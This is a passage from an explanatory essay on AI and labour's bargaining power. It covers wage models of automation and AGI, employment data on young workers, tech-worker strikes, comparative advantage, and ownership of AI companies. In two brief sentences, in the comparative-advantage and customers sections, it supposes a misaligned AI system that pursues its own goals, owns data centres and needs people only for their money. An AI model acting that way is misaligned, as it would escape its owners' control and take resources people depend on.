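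Both sides lose in the middle row, but the firm may be unable to stop the analyst from using the tool. At the old wage of 50, she would be better off using a chatbot and putting in less effort, and the firm's profit would drop to 30 unless it changed her job. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to language models, although many more had staff who used personal AI tools for work. Each worker gains by using the tool while her pay stays the same, but the employer then changes the pay.

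Managers do control the adoption of larger systems, and workers have an interest in resisting it. The analyst with a fallback of 5 would lose 15 from a change that gains the firm 1, so the firm's gain wouldn't cover the compensation she would need to agree. A worker who earns only enough to keep her from leaving has no rent to protect, so resistance should be strongest in jobs that pay well above that level. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the law. In Germany, elected works councils have the right to be consulted about new workplace technology and sometimes have a say in the decision. If a council blocked the system in the analyst's case, it would also prevent waste, because her job produces 70 net of effort before AI and 56 afterwards.

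Fahn and colleagues do not test this theory on data. They base its main assumption on studies in which AI helped weaker performers most. If AI made careful work easier by as much as it made coasting easier, the wage needed for careful work would stay at 50, and the analyst with a fallback of 10 would keep her good job. That could happen as AI gets better at checking its own work. Researchers could test the theory's prediction that performance pay should shrink among people with poor alternatives even when their tasks stay the same.

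### What the 2026 figures show

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 2022 that people would keep bargaining power where AI complements their work. His later paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest ($0.89 / 1.10 \approx 0.81$).

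The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. This pattern fits Brynjolfsson's earlier argument.

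The three economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample. Some of the gap also appeared before ChatGPT was released.

Other studies are mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point to US government records with broadly similar patterns by age and industry. But Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which found only modest early effects of chatbots on the labour market as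 a whole. That finding is compatible with a gap among young workers, since the payroll data show no widespread job losses either.

None of these studies covers actual negotiations, so their evidence on bargaining power is indirect. The clearest link is through workers' fallback options. A 23-year-old with an offer from an insurer has less reason to ask for more if other firms have stopped hiring people like her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has hardly adjusted so far, though weaker fallback options might be expected to lower starting pay. Perhaps the young people who do get hired have kept their leverage. Or pay may respond late, as it would if a machine affected the wage only once it offered the firm more than the firm already got from employing the worker. The change may instead be happening outside base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, as the summary *No Widespread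 Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) points out, and Fahn and colleagues expect those payments to shrink.

The labour share, which counts benefits as well as wages, should fall if workers are losing leverage, but it can also fall for other reasons. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 50. If a company with almost no employees then makes an extra 1 in profit, the share drops to about 49.5% even though nobody's pay has changed. To distinguish lost leverage from rising profits at such companies, researchers would need to check whether pay fell behind output within firms that kept the same kinds of workers.

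### Technology workers, and two strikes

Individual software engineers had a great deal of leverage until about 2022. In the Jacobin interview *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who have spent years organising in the industry, describe engineers who could leave a bad job and find another within weeks. Employers therefore gave them perks and wide discretion, and often tried to live up to their political values. Then interest rates rose, companies became less willing to spend on staff, and layoffs followed. Tan says companies also targeted staff in diversity, AI ethics and content moderation, partly to shift power back to management. The year's layoffs had passed the previous year's total by August, according to the episode notes for *How Mass Layoffs Changed Working in Tech* (2026), from the podcast Tech Won’t Save Us.

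The organisers' account of the loss of leverage begins in 2022, with interest rates and politics, although Jacobin's introduction especially blames AI. AI coding tools are unlikely to have started the decline, because it was under way before most companies had them, but they could make it last. An engineer laid off in 2023 could expect demand to recover when borrowing got cheaper, but one laid off in 2026 cannot be sure that the company will need as many engineers again.

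Engineers who can no longer bargain by quitting have to act together, and many don't know which operations they could stop. The New York Times Tech Guild, a union of the newspaper's technology staff, held a well-organised strike on Election Day in 2024, when the site could expect heavy traffic, but it failed to disrupt operations. Unlike a factory, software keeps running after workers walk out, until something breaks. Coding agents could help a company hold out longer, since a few managers might use them to make repairs. Tan and Redwine conclude that technology workers will find their leverage only by first picking smaller fights over particular grievances.

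AI is now giving them such grievances. Redwine and Tan say that organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and that the new campaigns are mostly about AI. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) includes a photograph of New York Times Guild members at the same newspaper rallying in May 2026 for stronger AI protections, along with better pay and health care.

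Video-game performers have already won a contract of this kind. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in July 2024 over companies' use of AI to copy performers' voices and movements. The strike lasted almost eleven months, and members approved a new contract in July 2025. Companies now need performers' informed consent to use digital replicas of them. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, so companies can't use replicas of the strikers to replace them. But a company might still use synthetic voices that aren't modelled on a specific performer. The length of the strike also suggests that companies could wait a long time for performers to come back.

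### Weak institutions or better machines?

The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank that favours stronger unions, attributes slow wage growth since 1979 to policy rather than technology (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*). It argues that governments failed to protect workers' right to organise, let the federal minimum wage lose value, and tolerated high unemployment. Its best evidence is from the late 1990s, when the internet spread through the economy and productivity growth jumped, yet pay rose for most workers because unemployment was low enough that employers had to compete for them.

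Other economists give technology a much larger role. Estlund cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure over four decades comes from falling relative pay among workers who did routine tasks in fast-automating industries. Bivens and Zipperer object that much research of this kind assumes competitive labour markets. In such markets, neither employers nor workers have any power over wages, so a change in pay must come from supply or demand, and technology is the obvious explanation. Leduc and Liu, who do allow for bargaining, acknowledge work by Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers that finds the decline of unions and the rise of shareholder power mattered more than technology.

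The institute has a strong case about the past. A court gave employers the right to replace strikers permanently, and no change in technology made that necessary. But the late 1990s may be a poor guide to the next boom. In Leduc and Liu's model, low unemployment pushes firms to automate as well as to raise pay, and the push to automate is stronger when machines are cheaper. Consistent with this, they find that wages and productivity moved together more closely in the 1990s than in the 1980s, and much less closely after the early 2000s. Bivens and Zipperer themselves acknowledge that AI could be the exception, though they saw no evidence of this in March 2024.

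The earlier wage example shows how both sides could be right at different times. The worker produces 100, has a fallback of 20, and splits the gain equally with the firm. Suppose a union raises her share of the gain from a half to three-quarters. If the firm has no machine, her wage rises from 60 to 80. If it has a machine worth 50, her wage rises from 35 to 42.5. If the machine is worth 80, there is no gain left to share, and she gets 20 with or without the union. Institutions that help workers claim a larger share therefore raise wages most while employers still need the workers.

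Estlund proposes making workers harder to replace. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. She would require them to justify dismissals, as most rich countries do, and would give workers elected councils with a say in decisions that displace them. Making dismissal more costly would give a worker something to bargain with, like the held-up permit in the earlier example, even when a machine could do her job as cheaply. US law already requires employers to bargain with a union over some automation. Officials have applied this duty to the introduction of desktop computers, but changes large enough to alter the direction of the business are usually exempt. Well over 90% of private-sector workers also have no formal collective voice at work.

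Estlund cites researchers at Cambridge who compared 117 countries between 1990 and 2013 and found that stronger employment protection went with a somewhat higher labour share and slightly lower unemployment in the long run. Economists used to warn that dismissal laws would destroy jobs, because firms would hesitate to hire people they couldn't fire. Another study found that more protection went with higher employment where protection was weak and lower employment where it was already strong. The evidence on works councils is weaker, with one review finding at most slight increases in wages and job security. These findings are averages from a period when few employers could replace an office worker with software, so they don't show how firms would respond if many could.

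A dismissal law also protects only people who already have jobs, as Estlund acknowledges. If AI is causing the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure, employers are replacing young workers mainly by not hiring them, which requires no one's permission. Making dismissal expensive could widen the gap, because a firm that expects to automate a job in two years would have another reason not to fill it now.

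## What would human work be worth if AI could do every job?

When a worker loses her job to a machine, her fallback is what she could earn in another job. That depends on how much work machines can't do. Economists study this by breaking jobs into tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, checks them against bank statements and explains the accounts to the owner. Software may take over entering invoices years before it can explain the accounts.

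In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe how automation displaces people from tasks they used to do, while new tasks reinstate them and raise both the demand for labour and the labour share. They find that employment grew more slowly in recent decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, reinstatement weakened, and productivity growth slowed.

New tasks may do little to protect workers from AI that can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models. Prompt engineers decide what output to aim for, draft a request, read the result and decide whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. If new jobs are mixtures of old skills, AI that already has those skills can do the jobs as soon as they appear.

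### Why wages can rise before they fall

Korinek and Suh model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Output requires some of every task, and extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage of another.

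Suppose machines can do a share $\Phi$ of tasks, and the economy has $K$ units of machinery and $L$ workers. In a simple version of the model, output is

$$Y = \left[\frac{\Phi^2}{K} + \frac{(1-\Phi)^2}{L}\right]^{-1}$$

as long as the human-only tasks keep everyone busy. The wage is what one more worker would add to output. With ten units of machinery per worker, each as productive as one person at any task it can do, the results per worker are:

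| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output if everyone stopped work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 0 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | 0 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% | 0 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 0 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 10.0 |

At first, automation raises wages because machines that had been idle do part of the work while people concentrate on the rest. Once more than about 70% of tasks are automated, people crowd into too few tasks and the wage falls. By 91%, one more worker adds no more to output than one more machine.

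The wage and the labour share are the same at 91% automation as at 100%, but workers have far more leverage at 91%. If everyone stopped work at that point, production would stop. If only half of them stopped, output would drop by 8% and the wage of the other half would rise from 1 to about 3.4. They could split their pay equally with the strikers and everyone would still earn more than before. At 100%, the same strike would leave the wage at 1. Workers can therefore have a lot of leverage even when their wage is low, if they are able to act together.

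The table's figures are for a fixed amount of machinery. But automation makes machinery more profitable, so people invest in more of it, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one case they consider, human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, so some always remain. With the values they use, wages grow by 2% a year if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year. Wage growth peaks at 18% a year when that share shrinks by 9% a year. If it shrinks by 12% a year, wages grow by 12%, and if it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages collapse to what a machine earns.

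When the human share shrinks by between 9% and 18% a year, wages rise more slowly than output, so the labour share tends to zero even though workers keep getting richer. (The paper states that it tends to one, but that can't be squared with its own growth rates.)

If human tasks do have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before it is complete. In a five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, which falls to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

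It seems more natural to assume that the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, because a brain has a finite capacity for computation. But Korinek and Suh note that people might refuse to automate some tasks, which would have the same effect as if those tasks were too complex for machines. They also find that if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, labour eventually loses its scarcity value even if some tasks always remain human, and that if AI automates research as well, productivity can rise fast enough for wages to start growing again after the collapse.

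### A ceiling set by the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that people know how to do every kind of work with machines, given enough computing. He includes physical work by counting the energy that machines use along with the computing. In his model, it still may not be worth using machines for every job, because computing is scarce and has other uses.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand as the economy grows, or else either growth stops or the price of that work rises without limit. He gives producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure as likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests this might include crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and even academic economics.

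Restrepo proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. If, for example, only people produced food while machines did everything else, food would become scarcer relative to other goods, because computing would grow and the number of people wouldn't. The price of food would rise until it became profitable to use computing to produce it. The price of supplementary work never rises that high, so that work may be left to people.

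From then on, the cost of computing limits what anyone can earn by working:

$$\text{wage} \leq A \times c$$

Here $c$ is the computing needed to do the most demanding work the person can do, and $A$ is what a unit of computing would produce if used elsewhere. People who work alongside machines at their most demanding task earn exactly this much. People whose best work is supplementary and not automated earn less, because employers would switch to machines if these workers cost more.

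The same limit applied in the earlier example of a worker who produces 100 for a firm. A machine that did the same work would bring the firm 80 after 20 in computing costs, and the worker's wage was also 20.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second. He doesn't give a price for computing, so suppose that $10^{15}$ operations a second rent for $2 an hour. Matching a brain would then cost $20 an hour at the low estimate and $2,000 at the high one, and wages could not rise above that cost. If computing became a hundred times cheaper relative to other goods, the caps would fall to 20 cents and $20.

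In Restrepo's model, what the capped wage will buy eventually stops falling, because once machines make everything, cheaper computing makes other goods cheaper too. A brain's capacity is only a stand-in for $c$, which depends on how efficiently a machine does the work. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while Korinek and Suh think it takes a brain the equivalent of billions. The cap for someone who does arithmetic is therefore far lower than a brain's capacity would suggest, and better software can lower the cap for other work.

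Labour's share of income could be no larger than workers' share of the combined computing power of people and machines. Four billion workers, each equivalent to $10^{16}$ operations a second, would total $4 \times 10^{25}$. Restrepo puts the world's current computing at about $10^{21}$, based on an estimate from early 2023. If it grew to equal the workers' total, labour would receive at most half of income. If it then grew another hundredfold, labour would receive at most 1%. With the high estimate for the brain, computing would have to be a hundred times larger to reach each of these points. Restrepo cites a long-run limit on computing of $10^{54}$, at which labour's share would be practically zero.

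He nonetheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing at all. In the table above, the wage is 1 at both ends and peaks at 4.7 in between. Workers at the peak would lose most of their pay but be no worse off than with no automation.

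Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly object in *Discussion* that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that growth may depend on scarce materials that computing cannot produce. Restrepo concedes that a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for such resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

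How suddenly pay falls depends on what is limiting automation. Restrepo finds that if computing is scarce, people move out of each task gradually as machines become affordable. If computing is plentiful and only a working program is missing, firms adopt the program as soon as it exists. When a program takes over the last task a group of workers can do, their pay drops to the cap at once. Until then, they can earn a large premium because nobody else can do work that the rest of the economy needs. They may therefore have the most leverage just before they lose it, and would do well to ask for lasting terms before then.

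Thompson and colleagues think the cost of computing could delay this for a long time. They cite Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that people would remain cheaper than computer vision at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also show that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% by 2015–2018. But by their own figures, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation would have, while more efficient hardware contributed the equivalent of a 45-fold increase, so the wage cap could keep falling even if chips stopped improving.

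If AI could do every job, the main thing people would lose is bargaining power. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". If labour received 1% of income in that economy, a strike by every worker in the world would reduce output by about 1%.

### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026), he accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs because there will never be enough computing power to do everything at once.

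In his example, a unit of computing could do $1,000 worth of doctoring or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor can do $200 worth of doctoring. Using the computing for medicine would give up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient. Although the AI is five times better at medicine, the doctor has a comparative advantage in it, meaning that she gives up less to do it.

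Smith's argument is compatible with Restrepo's cap. Replacing the doctor's $200 of work would take a fifth of a unit of computing, which could earn $400 in engineering, so replacing her isn't worthwhile. But if chips become so plentiful that the best remaining use of a full unit earns only $500, replacing her would cost $100, and she couldn't charge more than that for the same work.

Smith replies that no amount of computing would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that more AI makes society richer and richer people want more of what AI makes, so there are always more valuable uses for computing than the work people could do. Restrepo's model supports part of this. In it, the value of computing never falls to zero, but it rises without limit only if technology improves. When Restrepo adds automated science to the model, wages can grow forever, but labour's share of income still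 tends to zero.

Comparative advantage could therefore secure a wage, possibly a good one, but it doesn't secure a large share of income. Smith himself worries about a world in which doctors get a 10% raise and a few owners of AI become quadrillionaires. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle also doesn't determine how many jobs there will be. Nor does the principle give workers much leverage. If the doctor in Smith's original example refused to work, the AI's owners would save her $200 fee but give up $400 of engineering to replace her. Her refusal would cost them $200, and less if they had more computing.

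Smith also acknowledges that comparative advantage protects people when AI is short of something they don't need, such as chips, but not when both need the same scarce resource. Horses were still good at pulling carts after the car arrived, but they took up urban land and human effort that had become more valuable elsewhere, and their numbers collapsed. People and AI both need energy, and if AI's owners bid up its price far enough, workers could become unable to afford fuel or food even if their wages hadn't changed.

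He thinks governments would probably prevent this, and that it may never happen anyway, because chips are hard to make for reasons that have little to do with energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. Still, his 2026 introduction calls for some legal limit on data centres to keep AI from taking too much of the land and energy people need. His hopeful case depends partly on governments acting for people whose labour has lost much of its leverage. It also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, so it does not cover an AI system that pursued its own goals and owned its own data centres.

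### Bottleneck tasks

People would be in a much stronger position if a few essential tasks still needed human workers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that income shifts to the work machines do badly. Farming employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher and labour still receives about two-thirds of national income. Machines made corn so cheap that a pound of kernels costs about 10 cents at the farm, but a pound of corn chips costs around $4, mainly because people still do much of the work of processing, transporting and selling them.

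On this view, workers should hope that AI is vastly better than they are at the tasks it takes over, because an AI that is only slightly better takes people's jobs without making anything much cheaper.

The labour share falls in the table above as automation spreads, but here it rises because the amount of machinery grows while the share of tasks it can do stays fixed. If machines can do 80% of tasks and there are ten units of machinery per worker, the wage is 3.7 and labour gets 38% of output. With a hundred units per worker, the wage rises to 18.6 and labour gets 86%. More or better machinery helps workers as long as it can't do the tasks they have left. If it can, the wage falls to 1 and labour gets 1%.

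So bottleneck tasks can provide a high wage, a large share of income and leverage together, which neither comparative advantage nor Restrepo's supplementary work can do. These benefits would end under full automation, when, according to the AI Frontiers article, the owners of the machines would receive almost everything. The article says full automation is likely far off, partly because it would need robots that could do jobs like nursing. In the meantime, few people may be able to do the tasks that remain. When Korinek and Suh let workers in their model differ in skill, a shrinking group of stars earns ever more while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine earns its owner. The stars would hold any leverage, and they might not use it to help other people.

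### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers may want a person even if a machine does the job better. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since sport depends on human struggle. Restrepo thinks that enough computing could make up for most of what people value in human contact. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available and as skilled as the best in the world, and doubts that many patients would insist on a human. He has a point about therapy, where patients want to get better, but it is harder to see how his argument applies to a marathon. If customers are paying specifically because a person did the work, no amount of computing can replace the worker, and the wage cap no longer applies.

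*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) distinguishes relationships such as care and tutoring, objects whose human origin is part of their appeal, and work where someone has to take responsibility, such as medicine and law. The evidence is best for objects. In auctions the paper cites, people bid less for artwork if they believed AI had been involved, and even slight involvement lowered the price a lot.

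How much workers earn from work that has to be done by humans depends on how much people spend on it. If 10% of all spending goes to pay people for such work, labour gets at least 10% of income, however large the economy grows. The share could even rise, because richer people spend more of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment, as Thompson and colleagues note. But McGurk and Khachaturov warn that buyers might pay a high premium for human work and still support few livelihoods. A famous potter can charge more when machines make most pots, but that doesn't create demand for a billion potters. McGurk and Khachaturov also warn that care workers, many of them women and migrants on low pay, might not receive the premium on their own work.

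Most of these jobs give little leverage, because buyers can wait for a pot or do without it. Doctors and lawyers have more leverage where the law requires a licensed person to take responsibility. They could shut down hospitals and courts, but only until legislators changed the law.

Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps human by choice "nostalgic jobs", and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. They doubt that all of them would last, since it would be hard to defend human judges if machines were demonstrably fairer, and a robot priest might become hard to tell from a human one. They also consider a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it would first need to act in year 14. The economy would lose little output at first, but would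 eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

### How to tell which case applies

The most useful measure would be how much work stops when people stop working. A count of the tasks that remain human isn't enough, because 9% of tasks could halt the whole economy or hardly any of it, depending on whether they are bottlenecks or supplementary. Strikes give some evidence. The New York Times strike, for example, suggested that the paper could do without its technology staff for a short time. Researchers could collect similar evidence from power stations, ports and chip factories, and collect it again as automation spreads.

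The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise if the share of spending that goes to human-only tasks shrinks more slowly than the stock of machinery grows. In one of their scenarios, AI automates many tasks within a few years but a long tail of tasks remains, and wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine. During the collapse, workers would struggle to tell whether they were in that scenario or heading for full automation, and they might give up on institutions that they would need again.

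Restrepo's cap would show up in how employers set pay. Today an accountant's salary depends mostly on what other employers would offer her. If salaries in her field began to follow the rental price of computing, falling whenever a more efficient model came out, the cap would have started to limit her pay. Smith's exception would show up in how much energy and food an hour's wage buys, which could fall even if the wage itself held steady. The case for human-preference jobs depends on how much extra customers will pay for a person once the machine version is nearly free, and on how many people can make a living from that work.

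## Do people keep power as customers, owners and suppliers?

People whose labour has lost its value could still have other things to bargain with. They buy what firms sell, and some of them own shares or land. They produce much of the writing and imagery that developers train AI on, and a small number control the chips it runs on. As with labour, their bargaining power in each role depends on how much the other side would lose by doing without them.

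### Customers

If wages disappeared, the economy as a whole wouldn't run out of customers, because whatever it produces is somebody's income. That income would go to the owners of AI, who could spend it, so they wouldn't have to keep everyone else rich enough to shop. Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs* that demand can come from an ever smaller group of people with a stake in the AI economy. The richest tenth of Americans already account for nearly half of consumer spending, according to a Yahoo Finance article that a forum user reposted as *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*. Firms serving such a group would make different things, perhaps fewer cheap cars and more private rockets, and those that couldn't adapt would close.

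A misaligned AI system would need customers only for their money, which could also come from governments and perhaps from companies run by AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, which could own property and sign contracts in its own name while AI systems managed it. One such company could rent computing from a second and sell designs to a third. The proposal requires human owners so that courts can trace each action to a person, but it doesn't require many.

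Spending that comes from welfare payments gives people less leverage still. Suppose machines produce 200 units of goods and all the income goes to their owners. The government taxes the owners 20 and gives it to everyone else, who spend it on food and rent. These people now account for a tenth of all sales. If they threatened to stop buying, the owners could stop paying the tax and buy 20 units of something else for themselves. Leicht argues on these grounds that about the same amount of consumption would happen without the payments. (He allows that money might circulate at a different speed, but thinks interest rates and taxes could correct for that.)

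His argument holds for owners as a group, but not for every owner. If the payments stopped, a supermarket chain would lose sales that a rocket company would gain, so the chain would have a reason to lobby for the payments. People who live on transfers might therefore find allies among the firms that sell to them, as long as those firms have influence.

Customers who earn their own money are in a better position, at least against a single company. When they leave, the company loses its profit on their business, which can be much less than the price they pay. If a chatbot subscription brings in $20 a month and costs $15 to provide, the company loses $5 a month for each subscriber who cancels, or $5 million a month if a million cancel. But if computing is scarce and the company can sell the same capacity to a business for $19, it loses only $1 a month per cancellation. A boycott may do more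 damage by embarrassing the company in front of its staff and investors.

Boycotts are easiest to join when a rival offers much the same service, because people give up little by switching. But switching to a rival puts pressure on one company, not on the industry. Someone who wanted to boycott AI altogether would have to find out whether her bank, hospital and employer used it, and then do without the ones that did.

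### Owners

Ownership is a more promising substitute for wages. Shares pay dividends, land earns rent, and pension funds collect both for retirees. Owners don't need any skills to receive this income. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a person with an average holding of shares and land could live very well without a job.

Most people own far less stock than the average. Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* (2025) found that 62% of US adults owned some, counting funds and retirement savings. But the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that the poorer half of households held only 1.1% of shares and mutual funds by value in early 2026, and the next 40% held 11.6%, down from 21.2% in 2002. The richest tenth held the other 87% or so. The top 1% alone held about half, judging by dollar figures in *Corporate Equities and Mutual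 Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026) and the matching series for the next 9%.

Pension wealth is more evenly spread. The top 1% have about 12% of the savings in defined contribution plans, in which a worker's pension depends on how her investments do. That figure is the sum of the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) and its series for the top 0.1%.

Suppose the poorer half of Americans earn 15% of national income by working. If all income went to shareholders instead, this half would receive 1.1%, and the economy would have to grow nearly fourteenfold before their dividends matched their old wages. Pensions would reduce the time this takes, but people would need something to live on in the meantime.

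In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that the wealth gap would keep growing. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them. When the rich accumulated more capital, its return therefore fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this correction, and nearly all income would go to the robots' owners.

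Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect the figure for income to exceed 0.75 and perhaps reach 0.95. Poorer people's wealth is largely in their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or energy. The land under the house might not help them much either. The price of a median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of what a homeowner has paid for is the building and a location near other people.

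Differences in saving would concentrate wealth further. Suppose two families have equal fortunes and each earns a 20% annual return. If one reinvests 90% of that return and the other 60%, their fortunes grow by 18% and 12% a year. After 30 years, the first family is nearly five times as rich as the second. If neither can earn a wage, the second could catch up only by spending less or taking bigger risks.

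Trammell and Patel also worried that ordinary people couldn't buy into the companies that stood to gain most. Privately held firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and they cited xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an investment open to a sultan but not to a pension saver. Ordinary people can now buy into some of these companies. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, has traded publicly since June 2026, and Advisor Perspectives' *The Trillion-Dollar Trio Goes Public* (2026) reports that retail buyers got a little over 20% of the offering. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects index funds and workplace pensions to give more Americans a stake over time.

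These sales covered only a small part of each company. Morningstar (2026) expected SpaceX to offer less than 5% of its value, which would put retail buyers' portion at about 1% of the company. The terms given in *Anthropic IPO* (Parry, 2026) also come to less than 5% of Anthropic, at a valuation of $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion. By then, earlier holders had made most of the gains to date. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of its equity, or about $44 million each on average.

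Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to accumulate without limit. Savers will keep building machines only if the return covers the machines' loss in value plus a reward for waiting. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it. With another 3% for waiting, capital would have to return 33% a year forever, however much of it there was. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with owners receiving 70% or 80% of income.

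The point about obsolescence is probably weaker than it looks. Robots lose resale value because newer ones are cheaper or better, so the same savings buy more robotic capacity than before. Owners could write off 30% of every machine's value each year while the total work their machines did kept growing. Albrecht makes a stronger point when he says that a high share of income is different from all of it. If owners received 80% of income, most people would still live mainly on the other 20%, and their leverage would depend on whether production stopped without them.

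Shares also carry votes, which could in principle give people a say in what AI companies do. But if the poorer 90% of American households voted all their directly held shares and mutual funds together, they would have under 13% of the votes. Companies don't depend on small investors for money either. Trammell and Patel remark that if a few people held nearly all wealth, few firms would bother to go public to raise the little money everyone else had.

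### What protects ownership?

Shareholders depend on others to honour their claims. Today courts and police enforce those claims, and governments have reason to let them, since investors who feared seizure would move their money elsewhere. Large owners who keep reinvesting would still have this leverage under full automation. They might even have more, because Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile when robot factories can be built anywhere without waiting for skilled workers. A pensioner who spends her dividends would lack this leverage because she has no new investment to withhold.

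A small owner is protected mostly because the same rules protect richer people. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) describe a similar arrangement in taxation. If one rich person cheats, the others in effect pay for a legal system that forces him to contribute, and each of them complies because the same would happen to him. Developed countries already make large transfers to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value, so support for people who produce little can last a long time. But a rule that protects everyone can acquire exceptions. Leicht considers a plan to give each person a share of the world's computing power and asks what would stop others from taking those shares away if the owners had no other leverage.

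The landed aristocracy shows how owners can lose power even when nobody takes their property. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Their wealth was in farmland, while most of the growth went to factories and railways. The essay argues that AI will probably create new kinds of capital too, and that people are unlikely to be able to invest in all of them, since even today's index funds miss most start-ups. One reader replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families who survived revolution and land reform. Either way, the example is more worrying for people's power than for their comfort, because many nobles stayed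 comfortable after losing power.

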